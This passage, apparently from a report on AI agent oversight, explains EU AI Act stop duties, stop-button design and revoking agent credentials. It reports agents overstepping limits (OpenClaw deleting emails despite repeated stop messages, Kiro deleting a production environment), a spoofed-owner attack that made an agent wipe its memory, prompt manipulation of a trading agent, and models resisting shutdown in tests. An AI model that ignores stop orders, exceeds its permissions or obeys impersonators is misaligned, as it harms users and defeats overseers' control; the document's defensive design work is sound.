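Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider may build an oversight measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The instructions for use, which Perez notes must describe the oversight measures, may therefore include measures that the operator has to carry out.

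Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises such products. The wholesaler's lost orders would not count as such a risk. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

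Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is a reason to name them in writing. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. With a hosted product it may control none, which is another reason to ask the supplier about records.

Perez sees a weakness in the duty to suspend. The deployer monitors the system using the provider's instructions, and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover a risk that the provider missed.

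Both articles cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is products under EU safety law and their safety components. The second is systems for uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which include biometrics and, according to the National Law Review, employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider specifies. An agent that tidies a customer database is very unlikely to qualify, while one sold to screen job applicants probably would.

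An operator can also move an agent into the high-risk category by accident. Perez explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A business that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for supplying a stop button for a product whose code it cannot see. The original provider would normally have to help by supplying documentation, information about known failures, and technical access. It doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the operator should check the terms of service for such a clause.

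None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but a July 2026 European Union amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for products under safety law. The amendment did not change what the duties to provide a stop and to suspend use require. A system already on the market or in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private business that buys a recruitment agent in 2026 may therefore never have a legal right to a stop button and would have to get one through the contract.

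### Stopping rules in other laws

Few other laws would help. Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Some of the seven have not yet taken full effect. The 40 include technical standards and corporate policies, which are not law, and 13 American state laws on companion chatbots. Without those 13 laws, the proportion would be seven of 27.

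Of the seven, only the EU Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law concern a system in operation. In Korea, the head of a central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and a user could be an ordinary business. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures to correct, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension. The other four mostly affect a service or the right to use it. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content.

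Even the seven leave most of the practical questions open. None of them specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts, or who may return it to service and on what evidence. None provides for stopping an agent at several points at once. The EU Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. Perez found one partial answer to the question of what to preserve. Chinese measures from 2026 on humanlike AI services require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the records.

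Perez proposes that, before deployment, a plan for stopping the system should bind every company whose cooperation a stop requires. The EU Act already makes providers of high-risk systems sign written agreements with the suppliers of their models and tools, but these cover the help a provider needs to comply with the Act, not what the companies must do for each other when someone has to stop the system. The operator is not a party to these agreements, so its own contract is the place to settle which switch to use first, which records the supplier must save, and who must approve a restart.

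## Designing a stop control that non-developers can use

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, spent several weeks in early 2026 testing the open-source agent OpenClaw on a small practice inbox. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions from a messaging app on her phone. The trial went well, so she pointed the agent at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces her February 23 post and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

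A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the harness has to fit the conversation and all tool output into it. Yue's real inbox was large enough to fill the window, so the harness compacted the conversation, replacing older text with a shorter summary. According to Yue, her instruction to wait was lost when this happened. She was not sure this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

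At 6:00 p.m. Yue saw the agent's commands appearing on her phone and asked what it was doing. One command carried a comment about a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than February 15 except a list of emails to keep. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old." She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

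When she asked the agent about it afterwards, it apologized and wrote the approval requirement into its memory file as a permanent rule. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in that file survives compaction. But the new rule is still only text for the model to read. A permission setting in the harness that held every deletion for approval would have worked even if the model had lost the instruction.

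### Whether the emails were recoverable

Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues write that the agent had "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails by the time Yue ended the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete them. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds were deleted. In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent admits that it "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds.

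If the admission is accurate, the emails were probably recoverable. The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, where archived emails stay in the account. Users can restore trashed emails for up to 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, and the administrator of a business account has another 25 days after that. The screenshot shows only some of the agent's commands, so the others may have included a permanent deletion. None of these accounts covers whether Yue got her emails back.

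### What the project changed

OpenClaw already had a stop command that did not depend on the model. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before the change, the harness ended a run if the user's whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's three commands was on that list. Her version is unknown, but if it had this code, "stop" would have ended the run, while "STOP OPENCLAW" would have gone to the model as ordinary conversation.

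Within about two days of Yue's post, the project released a test version with a longer list of stop phrases. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), it adds "stop openclaw," "do not do that" and similar phrases, accepts several other languages, and ignores punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" All three of Yue's commands would now work. The notes don't mention her, but the wording and the date make a connection very likely.

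The harness still compares the whole message with the list, so it treats "stop deleting my emails" as ordinary conversation. "Wait" was one of the original six words, but in October 2026 it was not on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. According to the same page, users should ask the agent to end any background processes it has started, which is little help when the agent is ignoring requests.

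### Acting on the harness

The main design rule is that a stop control should act on the harness, the software that carries out the model's requests. This out-of-band stop makes the harness refuse the model's next request, so it works even if the model has lost or misunderstood its instructions, or resists being shut down, as some models have done in tests. A stop typed as a message to the model works only if the model obeys it.

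In OpenClaw, users type both kinds of stop in the same chat window, but the harness intercepts "/stop" and passes a request written as a sentence to the model. This is convenient for someone who knows the exact command. Under stress, though, people tend to type whole sentences, and nothing on the screen distinguishes a command from an ordinary message. A separate button is safer because the user doesn't have to word the request.

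A stop button is faulty if it only posts the word "stop" into the conversation. The trial before deployment should reveal this. If the agent replies in its own words that it has stopped, the button probably just sent the model a message. A button that acts on the harness, the software that runs the model, typically produces a fixed notice and cuts the agent off, sometimes mid-sentence.

If an agent can run commands on the machine that hosts its harness, as Yue's could, then in principle it can undo a harness stop by restarting the program or changing its settings, deliberately or by accident. It is better to have at least one stop that the agent cannot access, such as the computer's power switch or an administrator's page whose password is not stored on that machine. Revoking the agent's credentials also works from outside.

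### Pause, orderly stop and immediate stop

Stop controls differ in how they treat work already under way. A *pause* holds the agent before its next action and keeps everything in place so it can resume. An *orderly stop* brings the current piece of work to a safe state and then ends the run. An *immediate stop* ends the program at once, whatever it is doing.

Machine builders use a similar division. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts and lets them coast to rest. A category 1 stop uses power to brake the machine, then cuts the power once it is still. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

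| | Pause | Orderly stop | Immediate stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest machine category | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| In-flight actions | Finish, and the harness records the results | Finish, and the harness records the results | May finish with nobody recording the result |
| Queued work | Stays in the queue | The harness saves a list of it and clears the queue | May vanish, or may start again with the program |
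| Schedules | The harness should hold them, but many products won't | Off until someone turns them on | Unaffected, unless someone turns them off separately |
| Main danger | Someone resumes the agent with the same bad rule | Harm continues while the work finishes | Half-finished changes and unknown results |

The last row depends on what counts as one piece of work. The wholesaler's agent deleted 300 customers in twenty minutes, or one every four seconds. An orderly stop that lets it finish the current record allows at most one more deletion, but one that waits for a batch of 50 to finish could allow 50 more over about three minutes. Someone choosing a product should ask what counts as a task under its "stop after current task" setting.

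An immediate stop does the most harm when an action has several steps, as with the half-merged records. It can also cut the connection just after the agent has sent a payment, so nobody knows whether the payment went through, and a clerk who sends it again may pay twice. If the stop interrupts a mailing, only some customers get the new price list. If an agent only reads documents and drafts a summary, the operator can stop it at any moment without causing these problems.

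An immediate stop can also take longer to end the harm than a controlled one. A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power, so the machine may coast for longer than one that still has power for its brakes. Likewise, if an agent has sent a database a single command to delete 5,000 records, killing the agent's program may not cancel the command, whereas a program that is still running might be able to cancel it.

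ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with power to the machine's actuators cut off. By the same reasoning, a pause shouldn't be an operator's only control, because a paused agent keeps its access and can be restarted with a single click. The standard also requires a stop to remain in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. For the wholesaler, the midnight run would stay off until someone deliberately turned it back on.

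### One action that starts a sequence

Perez contrasts the simple stop of an escalator with the shutdown of a process plant, such as a chemical works, where the order of the steps matters. If someone shuts off the cooling before the reaction has died down, the reactor may overheat.

An agent that tidies a live database, like a chemical plant, needs to be shut down in sequence, but the person who has to stop it may know no more about it than a rider knows about an escalator. Chemical plant engineers work out the shutdown sequence in advance and put it behind a button. The person on duty performs one action, which satisfies the single-action rule of ISO 13850, and the equipment carries out the remaining steps in order.

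For the wholesaler's agent, the sequence behind the button could be:

1. The harness refuses all further requests from the model and switches off every trigger.
2. It waits for replies to commands it has already sent and records them.
3. It completes or backs out any half-finished merge by a fixed rule, without consulting the model.
4. It ends the program and lists every command whose result is still unknown.

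If steps 2 and 3 take longer than ten seconds, the harness should skip to step 4. The time limit forces an immediate stop if the orderly one gets stuck. Some machine drives similarly cut the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has stopped. At one deletion every four seconds, the wholesaler would lose at most three records in ten seconds, and step 1 should prevent even those losses.

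Only the developer can build this sequence into a hosted product. An operator who can't change the harness can still write the steps on a card, in the order that suits the agent: turn off the nightly trigger, press the product's stop button, wait ten seconds, then have the IT contractor disable the database account. This takes four actions and a telephone call, so it falls short of an emergency stop, but the operator doesn't have to work out the order while the agent is deleting customer records.

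### What the screen should show

Wang and colleagues' catalog of failures includes 38 incidents of "limited visibility," in which people could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or would do next. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a computer desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In another, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

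A stop screen should therefore cover those three things, along with how far the stop reaches and whether it has worked. At twenty past two, the wholesaler's office manager might see this:

| Item | Example | Where the information should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Running now | Customer clean-up, started 2:00. Next run: midnight | The harness and its schedule |
| Just done | 300 customers deleted, the latest four seconds ago. Reason: no order in 12 months | The database's change history |
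| Coming next | 140 deletions and 300 farewell emails waiting | The harness's queue |
| Reach of the stop | Ends this run, its sub-agents and the midnight run. Can't recall emails already sent | The developer's documentation, confirmed by a test |
| Result | No database change since 2:20:11. One command unanswered | The database and the harness |

The example uses plain words because many products display an agent's activity as raw commands. Yue could see on her phone what the agent was doing, but only as commands to a mail program, which an office manager might not recognize as deletions. Hiding these messages can leave the user with no information about what the agent is doing. In OpenClaw's chat, most of the internal messages appear only when the user turns on a detailed view, and the help page treats them as noise that people will want to remove. A line such as "300 customers deleted"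 would be more useful than either showing the raw messages or hiding them.

The "coming next" item can never be complete, because the model chooses each further action only when that action's turn comes. The harness can show commands that are waiting and runs that are due. If the agent has written a plan, the screen can show it, labeled as a plan.

It is hard to guess from a stop button's name what it will stop. OpenClaw's documentation describes "/stop" as ending the current run, clearing queued messages for that conversation, and ending any sub-agents the run started. The reply includes the number of sub-agents stopped, a useful detail that other products could copy. By this description, a run in a different conversation would continue, and a background process might too. An operator who sees "stopped" on their phone would have no reason to check for either.

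The simplest evidence that a stop worked is that no new changes appear in the systems the agent was changing. The wholesaler's agent made a change every four seconds, so if the database shows no change for thirty seconds, about seven expected deletions have not happened and the agent has very probably stopped. For an agent that makes one payment an hour, a short period without changes is little evidence, so the operator needs to see that the program has ended or that the payment service now refuses its requests. Until there is evidence that the agent has stopped, the screen should read "stop requested," because people who see "stopped" tend to walk away.

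### Stopping from a phone and by bystanders

Yue could give the agent work from her phone but, as far as she knew, could not stop it from there. Any operator who can start an agent remotely should be able to stop it from the same device, through a control that reaches the harness. In a hosted product, this might be a button on the administrator's page, and somebody should check beforehand that it appears on a phone screen. For an OpenClaw user, it could be a saved message containing only "/stop".

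OpenClaw's *Slash commands* explains that the Gateway, which is part of the harness, handles a slash command when the message contains nothing else. An operator who sends the command from a phone still needs a connection to the computer running the agent. If the network fails at either end, someone has to go to the computer, so the operator should keep it where a colleague can reach it and label it with the steps for shutting the agent down.

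Bystanders need a control that works without an account. In an office, this could be a page on the internal network that lists the agents by name, each with a stop button. The page needn't display customer data, and it shouldn't be able to restart anything. A warehouse worker who notices that orders are vanishing could press the button without finding the office manager or learning a password. The sequence the button triggers protects against half-finished work, so the worker doesn't have to choose between a pause and an immediate stop.

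A business can't reasonably give the stop button to people outside it, such as a customer who receives forty copies of an email, but it can include in the agent's messages a phone number that somebody answers whenever the agent is running.

### Checking who sent the stop

If anyone can stop an agent, somebody may do it maliciously. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live test environment, sometimes as attackers. One attacker changed his display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent already knew the owner, it noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused him. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted him as the owner. At his request, it shut itself down and deleted its memory and instruction files.

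The agent could detect the deception, but whether it did depended on the conversation. The harness should therefore check the sender's permanent account ID against a list of approved senders every time, before the model reads anything. It should ignore display names, because anyone can change theirs.

In this case, the owner would have lost some time from the shutdown alone, but the deletion destroyed the agent's records. A stop control should only halt the agent and leave its files, logs and queued work intact, so that a false stop causes only a delay. Deleting an agent's memory, changing its permissions and restarting it can be separate actions that require a stricter check.

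Strict identity checks delay the stop. If the office manager needs a minute to log in and enter a security code, the wholesaler's agent deletes another 15 customers in that time. The code may not arrive at all if the service sends it to a mailbox that the agent is emptying. For most office agents, being inside the building or using a company phone is probably enough proof of identity, since the worst result of an unauthorized stop is an afternoon of manual work. If stopping an agent could hurt someone, or if thieves would like to disable it, as with an agent that watches for fraud, the stop should require stronger proof, and a second person should be able to supply that proof quickly.

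### Redirecting an agent

Operators often want to redirect an agent rather than stop it, so they type a correction while it works. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents handle these corrections. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, contains 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code repository, a map, a shop and the shop's management pages. For each task, a language model rewrote the request to include a flaw and wrote the message that would correct it. The researchers reviewed the results by hand.

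The study used three types of interruption. An *addition* supplies a missing detail, a *revision* corrects a mistake, and a *retraction* drops a requirement the user no longer wants. By default, the interrupting message arrived after 60% of the number of steps the agent had taken when given only the faulty request. The table gives the share of tasks each model then completed correctly, calculated from the study's case counts.

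| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Captions in the study's appendix swap two of the outcome labels. These figures use the definitions in the main text, which fit the study's other results.

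The messages helped. Without the correction, Opus satisfied the user's real wishes in only 2% of the revision tasks. Interruptions rarely ruined a task that would otherwise have succeeded. In the addition tests, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining failure comes from the interruption, because Zou and colleagues compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the correction, but not with agents that had the complete, correct request from the start. Opus failed 45% of the addition tasks, but the tasks are difficult, and it might have failed many of them without the interruption. All six models also date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

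The study also reports that smaller models cope worse with late interruptions, when there is more finished work to correct. This finding is doubtful because the results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every site at three of the four interruption points, which suggests a copying error. The figures for Opus don't have this problem, and its success rate rose from 47% with early interruptions to 57% with late ones.

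An agent can acknowledge a correction and still leave the old instruction in effect in the software it is using. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an art museum in the city, instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the box and had the map recalculate the route.

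None of the tests in InterruptBench included an instruction to stop, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent's stop button works. Even a retraction only removed one requirement from a task the agent was still supposed to finish. Redirecting an agent depends on the model, which has to understand the message, change its plan and correct what it has already entered. Better models should improve at this. Halting requires nothing from the model, because the harness only has to refuse the model's next request. An operator can therefore reliably halt even an agent that fails every task in the benchmark.

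Some products blur the difference. By default, OpenClaw adds a message that arrives during a run to that run, and the model processes it at its next turn. An optional "interrupt" setting makes the message end the current run and start a new one. With this setting, Yue's question at 6:00 about what was going on should have ended the run, but a new run would then have started, possibly still without her instruction to wait.

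When an agent is doing damage, the operator should halt it before correcting it. If the office manager types "keep anyone who ordered in the past fifteen months" while the wholesaler's agent is running, the model may apply the new rule to the records it hasn't examined yet, and deletions already in the queue may go ahead under the old one. If the manager pauses the agent first, they can clear the queue, change the rule, and try it on ten records before letting the agent continue.

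## Cutting off an agent's access to accounts and tools

A stop button depends on the harness, which the operator did not write. An operator can also cut off the agent's access at the services it uses, such as a database, a mail server or a bank, which can reject the agent's requests whatever the harness does.

An operator can cut off an agent's access without understanding how the agent works. The wholesaler's office manager may never learn why the agent classifies customers as lost after twelve months without an order. To contain the agent, the manager only has to know which database account it uses to delete records, which mail account it uses to send email, and who can disable each account.

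The harness may need that access to finish an orderly stop, so if the stop button is working, the IT contractor should let the stop finish before disabling the database account. If the button isn't working, the contractor should disable the account immediately.

### Six places to cut off access

An agent needs an identity, valid tokens, a route to its tools, a network, a computer and sometimes money. Taking away any one of these restricts what it can do.

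| Cut-off point | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it misses | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Administrator of the firm's login system | At once for new logins | Tokens the agent already has; accounts outside the login system | The work of anyone who shares the identity |
| Tokens | The login system or service that issued them | From seconds to the token's remaining lifetime | Other passwords and keys; commands already accepted | Other programs that use the same token |
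| Tool gateway | The operator or the gateway's supplier | From the next call | Calls that take another route | Other agents, if the block covers the whole gateway |
| Network connection | Whoever runs the machine or the firewall | At once | Commands already sent; parts of the agent that run elsewhere | Everything else on that connection |
| Computing environment | The operator for its own machine; the developer or cloud company for a hosted one | Usually seconds | Queued work; schedules that restart the program | Other agents in the same environment; unfinished work |
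| Payment method | The cardholder or the bank | Usually at once for new charges | Charges the bank has already approved; all other harm | Subscriptions on the same card |

An operator can use several of these methods and still fail to stop an action. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that its program has ended. But the program has already put a message in a queue, so a worker on another system can still carry out the action. The paper proposes a "fence" at each service, a rule that refuses any action relying on the withdrawn permission. In a simulation without real providers, an action scheduled earlier still went through in all three runs without a fence, and the fence blocked it in both runs that had one.

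Zhu and Wang also treat missing evidence as "indeterminate," never as success. Operators can adopt the same rule. If the mail provider hasn't confirmed that it is refusing the agent's messages, the operator should assume the agent can still send them.

### Suspending the agent's identity

An agent's identity is the account or record by which services recognize it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states for it: registered, active, suspended and retired. An operator can withdraw the agent's access by suspending the identity instead of deleting it, which preserves the records that connect the agent to its actions.

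*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper on agents' logins and permissions, warns that if an operator revokes only an agent's current credentials, the agent's identity may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems, which an attacker could use later. The operator should therefore suspend the agent during the incident, and delete its identity only after investigating and deciding not to bring it back.

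### Refusing new tokens and invalidating issued ones

For most agents, the harness proves the agent's identity to an authorization server, which issues an access token. The harness then attaches that token to each command instead of sending a password. Many harnesses also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

Cutting off an agent takes two actions. The authorization server has to refuse new tokens, or the harness will fetch a replacement. The services also have to stop accepting the tokens the agent already has, or it will keep working until they expire.

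Whether a service stops accepting a revoked token depends on how it checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, describes two designs. Some tokens are reference numbers, and a service that receives one must check with the authorization server to find out what it permits. The server can then report that the token is no longer valid. Other tokens are self-contained and carry their permissions and expiry time under a digital signature, so a service can check them without contacting the server. A service that relies on this check alone will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

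According to *Inactive token still works*, a thread on the developer forum of Okta, a login company, a service that checks tokens locally will accept a revoked token until it expires. Kong's *OpenID Connect plugin continuing to process revoked tokens* describes the same problem in a gateway product. To fix it, the administrator has to make the gateway check every token with the issuer and turn off caching of the results, which delays each request by a network call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes such a delay as acceptable in most cases. It would hardly matter for an agent that acts every four seconds. The usual compromise is a short-lived token, which limits how long the agent can continue after the server refuses to renew it.

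Under the 2013 standard, a revocation request must come from the software that received the token, which here is the agent's harness, so the operator normally has to use an administrator's page instead. The server also gives the same success reply whether it has revoked a token or never recognized it, so a request with a mistyped token appears to succeed. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a firm's security software ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens with one request.

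Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, checks permissions every time a credential is used. As AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains, removing all of a credential's permissions therefore disables it before it expires, although the change may take a few minutes. Explicitly denying access is safer than only deleting permissions, because a storage folder or other resource may grant access through its own policy.

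AWS also has a button that revokes active sessions for a role, which is a set of permissions that people and programs can take on temporarily. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button blocks sessions that began before the click or up to about 30 seconds after it. An agent that takes on the role a minute later gets working credentials, so the operator must also prevent the agent from using the role again.

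### Okta's manual procedure

Okta sells software that manages logins for businesses, including those of AI agents. Its "kill switch" for agents is a manual procedure. According to Okta, an administrator must disable three things:

1. The AI agent record, which is the agent's identity in Okta.
2. The linked application, through which people sign in to use the agent.
3. The associated authorization server, which issues access tokens for the agent's resources.

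Okta's *AI agents* describes how an agent gets access to a resource. A person signs in through the application, the agent exchanges proof of that sign-in for further tokens, and the authorization server issues the access token that opens the resource. Other programs may get their tokens from the same server, so the administrator should find out which ones would lose access before stopping the server from issuing tokens.

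After all three steps the agent can't get new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them. If the wholesaler's agent had fifty minutes left on its token, it could delete another 750 customers. But if the agent's calls go through Okta's gateway, deactivating the agent record also blocks tokens that haven't expired, according to Okta.

An operator without that gateway should also revoke the issued tokens, then check that the database refuses the agent's next command. The check is necessary because a database that verifies tokens locally may still accept a revoked one.

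According to Okta's *Update AI agents*, an administrator can't deactivate an agent's only active credential, so someone who tries this first in an emergency will lose time. Deleting an agent from Okta doesn't delete it from the product that runs it, so the program may keep running and using any password or key that Okta doesn't manage.

The procedure does not start automatically. Okta advises administrators who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions, and it plans to add automatic triggers. SecurityBrief reported that Okta was introducing "Universal Logout for AI Agents," intended to revoke tokens across systems when an agent departs from expected behavior. Buyers should ask which of these functions already work and with which services.

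### Gateways, networks, computers and cards

A tool gateway is software that relays an agent's calls to its tools. According to Okta (2026), its gateway verifies the agent, controls which tools the agent can use, holds the credentials without exposing them to the agent, and logs each call. The operator can therefore block the agent in one place, and the agent has no copy of the credentials to use elsewhere.

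A gateway can't block calls that don't pass through it. Browser agents are the most obvious example because they bypass the controls on ordinary software calls, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes. To contain one, the operator has to end the user's logged-in sessions at each website.

If the agent runs on the firm's own machine, anyone can disconnect it from the network without a password by unplugging the cable. The contractor can then no longer connect remotely to investigate. The firm can't unplug a hosted agent this way, but if the database belongs to the firm, the contractor may be able to block the product's address at the firewall.

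Some hosted platforms let customers shut down a single run. Microsoft's *Stop a session* documents a command that terminates one agent session and leaves the agent in place. Systems also differ in how they handle credentials at a restart. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments called sandboxes, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when a sandbox restarts, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). On a simpler system, the restarted program may load the same stored password and continue.

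Freezing a payment card usually blocks new charges but not those the bank has already approved. If the agent uses the firm's main card, the freeze may also interrupt the firm's software subscriptions. A separate card for the agent avoids this, and the firm can set a low spending limit on that card.

### Stopping one request, session, agent or account

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. With it, the wholesaler could stop one deletion, the two o'clock run, every run of the clean-up agent, or every agent the firm has.

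MuleSoft's setup guide *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how to stop a whole agent, which it calls quarantine. A monitoring policy flags suspicious behavior, and a person reviews it and decides whether to act. If they do, the software blocks the agent at the model proxies, the gateways between agents and their language models. The harness then gets no new requests from the model to carry out.

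The operator must have set this up in advance. Each agent needs its own registered identity, and the blocking policy works only on proxies where someone has applied it. The feature is limited to gateways that the customer manages. Blocking the model does not disable the agent's database password, which still works for any program that has it.

According to MuleSoft, restoring a quarantined agent returns it to the state it was in before the freeze. The restore does not undo the agent's changes to data, but easy restoration makes false alarms less disruptive.

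### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that this led to a 13-hour interruption (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). According to The Standard, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention," and that this was one of two outages that were small but "entirely foreseeable."

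Amazon rejected much of this in a public reply, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it denied that the second outage had happened. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro requests authorization before any action, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected."

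The argument about AI's part in Amazon's outages continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents about a "trend of incidents" had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting on the subject. Amazon responded that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Neither the report nor Amazon's response settles what happened in December.

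Wang and colleagues and Amazon both point to the engineer's broad access, so an operator doesn't need to decide who was to blame. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the damage by hand. But if Kiro had used its own identity, without permission to delete that environment, AWS would have refused the command.

A separate identity also makes an agent easier to cut off. AWS warns that denying all access to a role disrupts everyone who uses it, so blocking an agent through a shared role could lock out the engineers trying to repair the damage. An administrator can deny a single session instead, but must first work out which session is the agent's. The logs may not show this, because services often record an agent's actions as the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

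After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. A second reviewer may notice that a role is too broad, but the agent's permissions still determine what it can do after the review. The wholesaler could give its agent a database account that can read customer records and mark suspected duplicates but cannot delete anything. Staff would then use the agent's list to delete records.

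### Read-only access and quarantine

An operator who suspects a problem can withdraw part of an agent's access, for example by switching it to read-only mode, where it can look things up but can't change them. If the product has no read-only setting, the IT contractor can usually get the same effect by changing the permissions of the agent's database account. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, restricts write access according to risk and requires any revocation to apply to tool calls immediately.

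An agent with read-only access can still leak data. The agent that exported 45,000 customer records from a financial services firm didn't have to alter any of them. If data may be leaving the firm, the operator should also block the agent's email and uploads.

Quarantine goes further by blocking the agent's traffic while keeping its files and logs for investigation. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends both quarantine and stop controls that "fail closed," meaning the agent stops if it can't reach the control to check whether it may continue.

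### Whether kill switches contain incidents

Smith (2026) argues in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that the kill switch is obsolete but containment is still possible. There are two good reasons to doubt that a single switch can contain an agent.

One difficulty in cutting off an agent is that its access is scattered. A firm may disable the agent in its login system but overlook an access key that someone pasted into a settings file a year ago. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the business software company ServiceNow, acknowledges that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches. The problem grows when an agent has passed its access to other agents.

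The business may also depend on the agent, which is why the Australian dispatch bot kept running. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and advises organizations to plan for one.

Pitre proposes graduated containment, in which the response depends on the risk and on the work the agent supports. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. If an attacker has manipulated an agent with a 10% discount limit into giving 100% discounts, the firm should "pull the plug." ServiceNow sells software for making such decisions, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but Wang and colleagues also conclude from their incidents that users need controls between full delegation and doing everything by hand.

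A small firm can write its own version in advance. The wholesaler's might look like this.

| What staff see | What they do | What continues |
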